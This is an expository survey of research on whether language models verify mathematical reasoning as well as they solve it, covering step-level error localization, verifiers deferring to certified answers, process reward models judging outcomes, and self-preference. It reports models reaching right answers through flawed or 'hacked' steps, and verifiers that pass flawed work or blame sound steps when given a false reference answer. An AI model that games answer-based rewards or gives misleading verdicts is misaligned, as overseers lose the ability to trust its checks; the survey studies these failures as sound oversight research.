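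The mismatch is worse when the student takes a different approach. In one of the paper's examples, the student wrote six steps and introduced an unknown x, while the reference solution took three steps and used no unknown. A model comparing the two has to work out which differences are errors and which are harmless. Srivatsa and colleagues measured how similar each comparison solution was to the student's work before the error. On PRM800K, the reference solutions scored 85.1 out of 100, while the corrected versions by the first five models scored between 92.9 and 95.9.

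The corrected version may also help because the model has to write it. In the other two conditions, the prompt asked only for the step number, which left the model no room to work through the solution. No condition had a model reason at length with the reference solution, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from the better match.

Asking for just a number also undermines the comparison between solving and locating, because the models were told to work step by step when solving the problems. GPT-4o scored 76.2% on solving after long reasoning and 39.3% on locating with an immediate answer.

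Qwen2.5-Math-72B is the clearest example of a model whose ability to solve problems did not carry over to checking. It solved the most PRM800K problems but was second worst at locating errors without help. Giving it the reference solution lowered its score on the grade-school problems from 45.0% to 30.4%, and giving it the corrected version lowered the score to 19.1%, about the same as random guessing. When it wrote corrections, it often left the student's error in place and added a false step later to reach the known answer. In one example, it did this even though it could solve the same step correctly on its own.

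### Solving the same problem helps only a little

Srivatsa and colleagues also tested whether models located errors more often in problems they could solve. The relationship was weak for every model. For PRM800K without a reference solution, GPT-4o's published coefficient implies that it located about 41% of errors in problems it solved and 34% in problems it didn't.

This seems to conflict with Luo and colleagues' finding that hard problems are also hard to judge, but the tasks differ. Their models judged whether an answer was correct, so a model that could solve the problem could compare its own answer with the one given. In the experiment by Srivatsa and colleagues, the models had to find the error in a solution already identified as wrong, and the right answer doesn't show where the error is. Luo and colleagues also measured how well a model could solve a problem over many attempts, which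 is more reliable than using one attempt.

Comparing whole models gives a different result from comparing problems. Among the five models in the table other than Qwen, those that solved more PRM800K problems almost always located more errors. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when they are reversed, is 0.9. Adding Qwen lowers it to 0.37. So Srivatsa and colleagues' conclusion that solving ability has little bearing on locating errors is too strong for general models. Their data suggest that general progress improves both skills, while training focused on solving can improve solving alone.

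### When checking appears to beat solving

Pandit and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion with Hard2Verify, their benchmark of olympiad-level solutions. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each check its own solutions. On all but a few problems, the share of steps on which a model's verdict matched the human label was higher than the share of steps it had written correctly. They suggest that a verifier may therefore not need to be as powerful as the model it checks.

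The comparison sets a very low bar. A verifier that accepts every step agrees with the human labels on exactly the steps that are correct, so its verification rate equals the solve rate. From there, each error it flags adds one agreement and each false alarm removes one:

verification rate − solve rate = (errors flagged − false alarms) / number of steps

A verifier's agreement exceeds the solve rate if it flags more incorrect steps than correct ones, even if it misses most errors. Across the whole benchmark, 1,080 of the 1,860 steps are correct, so accepting every step gives 58.1% agreement, which is the solve rate. GPT-4.1 flagged only about 110 of the 780 incorrect steps and wrongly flagged about 19 correct ones, but its agreement was still 63.0%, almost five points higher.

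Davidson and colleagues correct for this problem in their measure of verification by subtracting the score a verifier would get by always giving the more common verdict. On Hard2Verify as a whole, that leaves 29.7 points for GPT-5, 16.9 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.9 for GPT-4.1. GPT-5 is clearly checking the reasoning, but the correction doesn't show whether it is better at checking than at solving.

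Whole solutions allow a fairer comparison, because the solver and the verifier then face the same strict standard. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, and the other two models together wrote 38 out of 128. When checking all 200 solutions, GPT-5 accepted 85.7% of the valid ones and rejected 93.7% of the flawed ones. Claude accepted 97.6% and rejected 58.9%, well above chance, even though it almost never wrote a valid solution itself.

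Judging a solution to these problems seems easier than writing one. But flawed solutions contained about five incorrect steps on average, so a verifier had several chances to flag one. GPT-5 rejected flawed solutions much more often than it located their first error.

### Proving and checking the same problems

Kong and colleagues made a closer comparison in AdvancedMathBench, using 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Each model attempted the problems and also judged 91 proofs for the same problems. The table shows seven of the eleven entries. The score on flawed proofs depends on the verifier's reasons as well as its verdict.

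| Model | Proving score | Acceptance rate | Score on flawed proofs | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 62.1 | 53.3% | 63.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8 | 96.5% | 47.2 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 68.5% | 63.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 99.5% | 41.4 | 58.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0 | 81.5% | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 29.8 | 92.4% | 44.5 | 60.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.7 | 95.9% | 32.5 | 48.5 |

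Across all eleven entries, proving skill has a rank correlation of 0.784 with the score on flawed proofs but only 0.214 with balanced F1, which combines that score with the rate of accepting valid proofs. Better provers also tended to accept fewer valid proofs (a correlation of −0.492), which can offset their advantage on flawed ones. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost the same balanced F1, even though GPT-5.5 rejects nearly half of the valid proofs and Gemini accepts nearly all of them.

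The correlation with flawed proofs could partly reflect strictness, since a verifier that flags more proofs also catches more flawed ones. Kong and colleagues reduce this problem by grading the verifier's reasons, so a correct rejection scores lower if its reasons are poor than if they match the experts' analysis. GPT-5.5's high score therefore probably reflects some skill at finding faults.

Eleven entries are too few to estimate these correlations well, and two of them are GPT-5.5 at different effort settings. A standard approximation puts the correlation with balanced F1 between about −0.4 and 0.7, and the correlation with flawed proofs between about 0.3 and 0.9. The second correlation is therefore probably positive, but it could be modest.

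The result for balanced F1 also depends strongly on which models and problems are compared. Without the two weakest provers, gpt-oss-120b and Intern-S2-Preview-35B, the correlation with balanced F1 falls from about 0.2 to −0.4, and the correlation with flawed proofs falls to 0.6. But the models' undergraduate proving scores have a correlation of 0.6 with their balanced F1 on the full set of 888 proofs. That comparison doesn't match the problems used for proving and checking, but it includes many more of them. The safest reading is that very weak provers are also weak verifiers, and that among strong provers, proving rank does little to predict which model checks best.

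Kong and colleagues also compared the errors GPT-5.5 made in its own proofs with those it missed when checking proofs. Of its 94 failed proofs, 41 pursued the wrong goal or misread the problem, 26 had errors in the reasoning and only 2 had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument. But reasoning and structural errors made up 99 of the 112 errors it missed. They conclude that avoiding an error in one's own proof doesn't guarantee noticing it in another proof. This is plausible, but the counts alone don't establish it, because many of the proofs it checked came from weaker models, which make more such errors, so GPT-5.5 had more of them to miss.

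### Two partly separate skills

The evidence suggests that solving and checking are partly separate skills and that neither is always easier. Checking looks easier than solving when the problem is hard and the verifier only has to reject a solution with several errors. It looks harder when the problem is simple and the verifier has to identify the exact step that is wrong, especially if it can't reason first.

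Solving and checking both seem to depend on the ability to work out whether a mathematical claim is true. This would explain why reasoning training aimed at solving also made models much better critics, and why strong provers tend to find more faults. A verifier also has to follow an approach it would not have chosen and decide which omissions a reader would accept. Practice at solving doesn't necessarily teach either skill, and GPT-5.5's many rejections of valid proofs suggest that it sometimes fails to.

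Solving scores help rule out verifiers that are too weak for a problem, but they are a poor way to choose between strong ones. That choice requires measuring how often each candidate accepts valid reasoning and finds the faults in flawed reasoning, preferably on the kind of problem it will check.

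## Verifiers that judge the answer instead of the steps

A verifier that can solve a problem, or that has the answer in its prompt, can judge a chain of reasoning without checking its steps. It compares the chain's conclusion with the answer it has and treats a match as a sign that the reasoning is sound. In an invented example of how this can go wrong, the task is to simplify 16/64.

- Step 0 notes that the digit 6 appears in both the numerator and the denominator.
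- Step 1 strikes out both 6s and answers 1/4.

This chain reaches the right answer by an invalid method, which would also turn 26/63 into 2/3. A verifier that only compares answers accepts the chain.

If a chain's final answer differs from a known correct answer, the chain contains a fault, but the comparison doesn't show which step failed. If the answers match, the chain may be sound, or it may be a right-answer flawed chain, which reaches the correct answer through at least one unsound step.

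### How common right-answer flawed chains are

For each part of ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers before experts checked the steps. Readers can calculate from their counts how a rule that only compares final answers would score.

| Part of ProcessBench | Flawed chains among right answers | Rejection rate of the rule | Balanced F1 of the rule, detection |
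|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 96.6% | 98.3 |
| MATH | 18.8% | 84.2% | 91.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 75.6% | 86.1 |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 65.9% | 79.4 |

A rule that accepts any solution with a correct final answer approves every sound solution but never locates an error. On Omni-MATH it would approve 500 solutions, 259 of them flawed, and its detection score would still look respectable at 79.4. The share of right answers reached through flawed steps rose with problem difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, and no model was much worse than the rest.

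Other studies found that even higher shares of correct answers to hard problems had flawed reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human graders found sound reasoning behind only 58 of 117 correct answers to competition-style problems, and behind none of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* cites a study by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 olympiad shortlist problems. In that study, 12.5% of the correct final answers from OpenAI's o1 came with a fully correct solution, and none of those from DeepSeek-R1 did.

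Training that rewards only the final answer can't discourage flawed solutions that reach the right answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorted such solutions from a model trained this way into six types. In one type, "Miracle Steps", the solution reaches a crucial result or the answer in a way that annotators could not follow.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied newer models and a broader fault they call solution hacking. A model hacks a problem if it gets the right answer by guessing, searching or extrapolating at the step the problem was meant to test. Using an automatic judge, they measured hacking rates of 2.2% on common problems, 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. Across frontier models, 8.2% to 44.1% of right answers were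 hacked.

These figures count some solutions as hacks even though their reasoning is sound. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it skips the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so the match proves the answer, and a verifier would be right to accept the chain.

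On 300 solutions labeled by experts, the judge found 61% of the hacked ones, so Ren and colleagues describe the rates they report as lower bounds. But the published figures imply that the experts had labeled about a third of the flagged solutions clean, so the true rates could also be lower than reported.

Many errors in chains that reach the right answer are harmless. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which earlier steps each step relies on in the long output of reasoning-trained models. Of the erroneous steps, 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of work. Another 6.0% fed into an answer that was still correct, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. How serious it is for a verifier to accept a flawed chain with a right answer therefore depends on the kind of error.

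### Giving the verifier the answer

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon and colleagues measured how verifiers use a reference answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 physics questions from HLE in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but a false step.

Eight verifiers, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, read the solutions with no reference answer, with an answer described as unverified, or with an answer certified as correct. In a fourth condition, they gave a verdict without the answer, then saw the certified answer and could revise their verdict. The table gives averages over the eight verifiers. The last row shows the results of a rule that flags a solution whenever its answer differs from the reference.

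| Access to the answer | Balanced accuracy | Localization rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 26.1% |
| Unverified | 71.2% | 29.1% |
| Certified | 79.6% | 37.9% |
| Certified, after a first verdict | 78.3% | 41.8% |
| Answer comparison alone | 88.8% | 0% |

Giving verifiers the certified answer closed 44% of the gap to perfect balanced accuracy, but only 16% of the gap to perfect localization. A rule that only compares a solution's final answer with the certified one rejects the 83 wrong-answer solutions, which are 77.6% of the flawed ones, and accepts all the sound ones. Its balanced accuracy is 88.8%, higher than the verifiers averaged in any condition.

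Splitting the solutions into groups shows where the gain came from. These rates are approximate, worked out from the published averages.

| Solutions | Number | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the certified answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 83 | 65% | 95% |
| Right answer, false step | 24 | 52% | 44% |
| Sound | 130 | 34% | 24% |

Yeadon and colleagues report that the rate rose by 29.9 percentage points on solutions with wrong answers. On flawed solutions with right answers, it fell by 8.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 19.6 to a rise of 3.0. This is no evidence of a gain, but it doesn't establish a loss either. The prompt included an explicit warning that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

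Certification also made weak verifiers nearly as good as strong ones at flagging solutions with wrong answers. Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2% of them and Claude Fable 5 flagged 98.8%. Without the answer, Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy over all solutions was 52.8%, barely above chance, while Claude Fable 5's was 84.4%.

The same asymmetry appeared when verifiers reconsidered solutions they had previously passed. After learning the certified answer, they flagged 93.8% of the solutions with wrong answers but only 18.0% of the flawed ones with right answers.

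Having the answer did help verifiers locate errors to some extent. The chance-corrected skill score for localization rose from 0.199 to 0.306. On the 19 solutions with the clearest labels, localization rose from 38.2% to 63.2%. But verifiers also flagged a step after the first error more often, in 34.7% of verdicts, up from 20.9% without the answer. They may have worked backward from the wrong conclusion and stopped at the first problem they met, though the experiment doesn't test this.

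### Changing the answer but not the chain

Solutions with wrong answers may differ from those with right answers in other ways, such as how obvious their errors are. To remove these differences, Yeadon and colleagues kept each solution the same and changed only the answer labeled as correct in the prompt. They tested seven of the eight verifiers this way.

In the first version, the prompt said that a flawed solution's wrong answer was correct. The verifiers flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when they had no answer. They even passed solutions whose errors they had found without an answer. In 177 cases, a verifier with no answer had located the first error exactly. It passed the solution in 98 of those cases when given the matching false answer, compared with only 2 when given the true answer.

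The second version used 50 sound solutions and certified a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Flagging rose by 58.0 points. The verifiers newly flagged a sound solution 199 times, and in 165 of these they blamed a middle step instead of the conclusion. Someone who read only the verdict would see a complaint about a specific step, with no sign that it came from a conflict between two answers.

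Stronger verifiers were no better at resisting a false answer. When given no answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84.1% of the wrong-answer solutions and Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3%. When given a false answer that matched the solution's, they flagged 26.8% and 19.2%, lower rates than any other verifier had when given no answer.

### Whether relying on the answer is a mistake

It would be irrational for a verifier to ignore a trusted answer, because the answer is evidence about the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues partly accept this defense of the verifiers. In their data, 45% of all solutions are flawed (107 of 237), but only 16% of those with a right answer are (24 of 154).

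Suppose a verifier detects a possible error in a step, of a kind it detects three times as often in flawed solutions as in sound ones. If it has no information about the correct answer, the probability that the solution is flawed is 3 × 107 / (3 × 107 + 130) = 71%, and it should flag the solution. If the answer is known to be right, the probability is 3 × 24 / (3 × 24 + 130) = 36%, and it should let the solution pass. The verifiers in the false-certificate experiment were told that the answer was known to be correct, so some of their changed verdicts were reasonable given that information.

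This explanation fits vague doubts better than specific findings. A false identity is false whatever the final answer is, and the task in the prompt was to find the first false step, not just to check whether the answers match. There would therefore be no reason to drop an error that a verifier had really confirmed.

The reply also depends on the reference answer being reliable. While preparing the dataset, Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 HLE questions and judged the reference answer wrong or physically defective for 16 of them. When people use a verifier to oversee an AI system on a new problem, they usually have no reference answer, so a score obtained with a reference answer overstates how well the verifier would do.

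The evidence on flawed solutions with right answers comes from only 24 solutions, and the labels on two thirds of them were disputed. The people and models that labeled the solutions had the reference answers, which could have made subtle errors easier to miss when the final answer was right. The false step undermined the argument for the answer in only two of the 24. One of those two responded to a question that asked, in part, whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The solution argued from a fall in amplitude and answered "down", which happens to be right for the frequency too.

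Two such cases are too few to show how well verifiers detect a faulty argument for a right answer. The experiments with false certificates don't depend on these 24 solutions, and their effects are large and in the same direction for all seven verifiers, so I'd give them much more weight.

Other research finds that models defer to a reference, though not always. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had models mark answers to 1,151 school and university physics questions. The marks were more accurate when the models saw official solutions and less accurate when they saw deliberately false ones, although the models still ranked the answers about as well.

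*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found the opposite failure in factual question answering. When the researchers swapped in a different reference answer, models often ignored it and relied on their prior knowledge, particularly for well-established scientific facts. Models may therefore defer most to a reference answer when they can't easily settle the question from memory, as in a long derivation.

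A correct reference answer can also make no difference. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four models the correct answer on PRMBench, the benchmark of planted errors. Accuracy at finding the first error changed by about one percentage point for each model, and 11 of 12 comparisons of overall performance showed no significant difference. We would expect this from the physics results if the planted errors usually leave the final answer unchanged, because comparing it with the correct answer would then not reveal an error.

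### Best-of-N selection and process reward models

A PRM can judge outcomes without seeing a reference answer, because it can learn to predict whether a solution will end correctly. Zhang and colleagues argue that the usual way of evaluating PRMs encourages this. In best-of-N evaluation, a model writes N solutions to each problem and the PRM picks the one it rates highest. The PRM gets credit if that solution's final answer is correct.

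Suppose only one of eight solutions has the right answer, but it reaches that answer through a false step. A PRM that detects the false step rates the solution low and probably picks a wrong answer, while a PRM that misses the step is credited with picking the right answer.

Two models can get almost the same best-of-N results and still differ greatly in their ability to check steps. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B with Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, which was built to give a whole solution one score. When each model picked the best of eight solutions, average accuracy on seven test sets was 69.3% for the PRM and 68.9% for the RM. On ProcessBench, where the RM scored the solution piece by piece, the PRM's balanced F1 was 78.3 and the RM's was 38.9.

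Zhang and colleagues offer evidence that PRMs have shifted toward judging outcomes. A solution's rating depends largely on its lowest step score, and in four open PRMs that score fell on the last step, which typically states the answer, for more than 40% of solutions. The share was much lower for their own two PRMs.

The position of the lowest score is indirect evidence, since a PRM could rate the last step lowest because it really is the worst. A more direct check compares how often a PRM locates the error in chains with wrong answers and in flawed chains with right answers. Zhang and colleagues published the rate for flawed chains with right answers on each part of ProcessBench, and the rate for chains with wrong answers can be calculated from their overall results. The first three PRMs in the table are among the four that often gave the last step the lowest score.

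| PRM | MATH, wrong answer | MATH, right answer | OlympiadBench, wrong answer | OlympiadBench, right answer | Omni-MATH, wrong answer | Omni-MATH, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 19.0% | 12.8% | 15.4% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 14.7% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 47.0% | 26.6% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 14.4% | 13.1% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 38.0% | 27.7% | 28.2% | 18.0% | 24.2% | 20.8% |
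| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68.0% | 68.1% | 58.0% | 48.4% | 54.8% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 73.8% | 76.6% | 69.6% | 62.7% | 65.0% | 64.5% |

On MATH, the three older PRMs find errors less often when the final answer is right, and Skywork's detection rate falls by almost half. The two Qwen PRMs show no such drop. This pattern fits the idea of drift toward judging the answer. But on Omni-MATH the older PRMs find few errors whether the answer is right or wrong, so a preference for right answers can't be their main problem there. On OlympiadBench even the Qwen PRMs do worse on chains with right answers, perhaps because the errors in them are subtler.

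Zhang and colleagues did not train the same PRM with and without pressure from best-of-N selection, so their results do not establish whether that pressure caused the drift. The training data could also explain it. Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels depend on whether continuations reach the right answer, and EurusPRM derives its step scores from labels on whole responses. Either method could produce a PRM that judges outcomes, regardless of how its developers evaluated it.

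*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) raises a similar concern about critics, because training also typically rewards reasoning models only for their answers.

Sampling more solutions also does not substantially reduce the share of right answers with flawed reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found this by having people read solutions chosen by best-of-N and by search methods guided by reward models. The problem was worse for pass@N, which counts a question as solved if any of N attempts reaches the answer, because each extra attempt is another chance to be right by luck.

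### Tests that expose the shortcut

The easiest precaution against a verifier judging the answer instead of the steps is to withhold the reference answer, as Ren and colleagues did with their judge of solution hacking. However, a capable verifier can still solve the problem itself and compare answers. Instructions may discourage this, but they can also conflict. One baseline prompt in *AgentV-RL* (2026) includes an instruction not to solve the problem again, but also one to use the expected answer to find errors.

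Verifiers can be scored separately on solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps. This score is useful whether or not the verifier knows the answer, because a matching answer doesn't help it locate the error. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions, but an overall score can hide how well a verifier does on them. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the reference derivation and answer when they validated it on 200 ProcessBench solutions. It located 85 of 100 errors exactly and passed 97 of 100 sound solutions. These solutions came from the GSM8K and MATH parts, where a uniform random sample of 100 flawed solutions would include only about ten with a right answer. A verifier could miss all ten and still score 85.

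Researchers can also construct flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) has a model answer a question correctly but give a wrong explanation, without hinting that anything is wrong. An evaluator then has to reject the explanation. Such examples are easy to produce, though a deliberately bad explanation may be more obvious than a natural mistake.

Another method is to delete a step that the answer needs. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, did this to worked solutions to grade-school problems, and four fairly small open models accepted between 78% and 99% of the altered solutions. Madiraju points out that accepting a solution is defensible if a reader can easily supply the missing step, because the models were asked whether the answer follows. One model also called nearly every solution valid, with or without the deletion.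 The test needs some plainly invalid solutions as a control before a high acceptance rate can count as evidence that models judge the answer instead of the steps.

*Beyond the First Error* (2025) compares two sets of solutions with correct final answers. Solutions in the first set have no errors, while those in the second contain a mistake that is later corrected. The open PRMs it tested were less accurate on the second set. A preference for right answers can't explain the difference, since every answer is right. This suggests the PRMs have trouble following corrections.

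Swapping the certified answer is the most direct test of whether a verifier relies on it, because nothing else changes. The test needs no step labels beyond those a benchmark already has, and it can reveal this reliance even in a verifier with an excellent ordinary score. Any evaluation that supplies a reference answer should also report the verifier's localization rate and the score of a rule that only compares answers, since both take almost no extra work to add. The verifier has to beat the rule's score before its own score is much evidence that it reads the steps, and the rule's localization rate is always zero.

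## Checking one's own reasoning and checking another model's

A verifier that checks its own work by solving the problem again and comparing answers may repeat a mistake and so fail to notice it. This is one of at least four possible reasons why models miss their own errors. For each reason, the table lists an experiment that can isolate it.

| Possible reason | Experiment | Result if the reason is right |
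|---|---|---|
| The verifier lacks the knowledge that the solver lacked | Have the model solve the problem again without seeing its answer, or give it the missing knowledge | It repeats the error, but finds it once it has the knowledge |
| The verifier favors text like its own | Hide the author, and compare the model's wrong answers with equally wrong ones by other models | It accepts its own more often, even when the others make the same mistake |
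| Its earlier reasoning is still in view | Show it the same text in a new conversation | It finds the error there |
| The errors are harder to see | Give the same errors to other verifiers | They miss them too |

The reasons can overlap. For example, if most models lack the same piece of knowledge, they will all have trouble spotting errors that depend on it.

### Self, same-family and cross-family checking

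In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Sixteen were base models, trained only to predict text. The other 21 had further training and came from four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek's distilled R1 models. The models solved problems from nine sets covering mathematics, Sudoku, logic formulas, matrix multiplication, science, social science and common sense.

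Each verifier then read a problem and a solver's response, reasoned about it, and judged it correct or incorrect. The solver could be the same model, another model from its family, or a model from a different family. The prompt described every response as a student's and did not include the verifier's earlier conversation. The results therefore cannot be due to the verifier being told which model wrote a response or seeing its own reasoning from an earlier conversation.

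Lu and colleagues measured how much a verifier would help a solver that keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer:

gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose 60 of a solver's 100 answers are correct. One verifier accepts all 60 and 30 of the 40 wrong ones. Another accepts 36 of the correct answers and 6 of the wrong ones. Both give the right verdict on 70 answers, but precision is 60/90 = 66.7% for the lenient verifier and 36/42 = 85.7% for the strict one. Their gains over the solver's 60% accuracy are therefore 6.7 and 25.7 points.

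The measure can exaggerate the benefit. If the solver always fails on the same 40 problems, trying again produces only more wrong answers and no real gain. Lu and colleagues checked the measure by resampling answers for 144 pairs of solver and verifier. The measure predicted the improvement better when they allowed ten attempts than three. This supports using the measure to compare pairs, but not to forecast the exact improvement.

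Cross-family checking generally brought the largest gains and self-checking the smallest. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. The DeepSeek models are distilled versions of Qwen models, and this overlap between families may have made the cross-family advantage look smaller than it is.

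### Similarity between solver and verifier

Lu and colleagues tested whether similarity between solver and verifier matters by converting the solutions of 12 models into vectors and measuring how close two models' solutions to the same problems were. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resembled their own, and the gains from verification were lower. Across 24 same-family pairs, verifiers also accepted more wrong answers as similarity rose, but the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

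A repeat of the analysis instead measured similarity as the probability that the verifier assigns to the solver's text, adjusted for how predictable each solver is. Verifiers more similar to the solver again accepted wrong answers more often. Because of the adjustment, the analysis mainly compares different verifiers on the same solver's answers, so the difficulty of that solver's errors can't easily explain the result. Some verifiers may still be more lenient than others for unrelated reasons.

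Similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so these results don't show that models like familiar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how shared mistakes alone can mislead a verifier, which marks a wrong answer as correct if it reaches the same answer itself. In that paper, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) controlled for the models' accuracy and still found that judges gave higher scores to models that behaved more like them.

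For reasoning chains, the mechanism should be strongest when the verifier solves the problem itself and compares answers. It should be weaker when the verifier checks each written step, because a model may easily recognize a false step even if it would have made the same mistake. Lu and colleagues' experiment can't test this because it scored verdicts only by whether the final answer was correct. A flawed chain that reached the right answer counted as correct, and no verifier had to locate an error.

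### Why strong reasoning-trained models gained least from checking themselves

Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has missed an error in one check is likely to miss it again in another.

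The explanation is plausible, but a word such as "wait" doesn't prove that a model has checked anything. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which most apparent self-checks had little effect on the final answer.

Part of the result also comes from the solver's starting accuracy. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points, however good the verifier is. A strong model that checks itself therefore has little room to improve, while many of the solvers it checks from other families are weaker and have more room. The strong model's few remaining errors also tend to be on harder problems, which could explain why it accepts more of its own wrong answers.

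The effects of training beyond the base model support the same conclusion. Training made both Qwen families better at solving, but they gained less from self-checking and accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. The gains may have fallen only because the solvers were stronger. But gains from checking other families' answers rose, and the solvers being checked were mostly the same before and after training. The training therefore probably made the models better verifiers, though less useful for checking themselves.

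### Hard2Verify's results by author

In Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge every step of solutions by all three models. Both Gemini and GPT-5 rejected flawed steps least often when Gemini had written them, so Gemini's errors were probably harder to spot. Gemini's result alone would have looked like a bias towards its own work. All three verifiers rejected flawed steps most often when Claude had written them.

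Difficulty therefore explains part of Gemini's weakness on its own errors, but not necessarily all of it. If Gemini were also biased toward its own reasoning, its performance would drop more than GPT-5's when the two models check Gemini's flawed steps instead of GPT-5's. Pandit and colleagues don't report that comparison. The number of steps also overstates the evidence, because a verifier that misses one error may also accept the later steps that build on it.

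Difficulty is less able to explain the verdicts on correct steps. Gemini accepted 92.86% of its own correct steps but only 85.09% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also tended to accept its own correct steps more often, though its rates varied less. If Gemini's steps were easier to accept, GPT-5 should have accepted them more often than its own. Each model may more easily follow an approach it would have taken itself, or it may be biased toward its own style. Either way, a model can wrongly accept its own flawed steps and wrongly reject another model's sound ones.

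### Controls for self-preference

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study using medical images, used the strictest design for separating a model's bias towards its own answers from general leniency. Six open vision-language models judged their own and each other's wrong answers to questions from five datasets. Each judgement used the same prompt in a new conversation, without revealing which model wrote the answer. The statistical analysis accounted for how lenient each verifier was and how easily verifiers accepted each solver's errors.

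All six models still accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times higher. For example, if a verifier accepted another model's wrong answers 60% of the time, it would accept its own about 78% of the time at the low end of that range and 93% at the high end.

The design rules out the possibility that seeing their earlier reasoning influenced the models, and it makes general difficulty an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the models prefer their own text. When Jin and colleagues had models solve the questions again without seeing their wrong answers, the models gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases. A model that misreads an image the same way twice will accept its own answer even if it has no preference for its own writing. Gaps in knowledge or perception therefore seem the most likely main cause.

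This result applies only partly to reasoning chains. The answers were short, so the verifier had little to examine apart from the image. A chain contains intermediate claims that the verifier can test separately. But if a step depends on a false belief that the verifier shares, such as a misremembered theorem, hiding the author won't help either.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier work greatly overstated self-preference. In the usual test, a judge chooses between its own answer and another model's. If it picks its own answer when that answer is worse, researchers count this as bias. But the judge may choose badly just because it finds the question hard. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's wrong or inferior answer with one from a third model that had also failed the question, and measured how often the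 judge picked the substitute.

On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Llama-3.2-3B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 30.6%, which would count as bias under the usual test. It gave the substitutes 35.7%, so it showed no preference for its own. Across 37,448 comparisons covering several kinds of task, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. On MATH500 the average excess was close to zero, and 7 of 11 models showed none. Some larger Qwen models still showed an excess, including 20 points for Qwen2.5-72B, though that figure comes from only 20 problems.

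The conclusions also held when the substitute gave the same wrong answer as the judge, though with more uncertainty. Because this comparison keeps the mistake the same and varies the author, it suggests that a model's preference for its own text is usually a minor part of the problem in mathematics. But choosing between two complete answers is easier than finding an error in one, since the better answer can reveal what is wrong with the other. The test also used older models without reasoning training. Asking them to reason before choosing reduced the bias in some cases and increased it in others, so longer critiques may not remove it.

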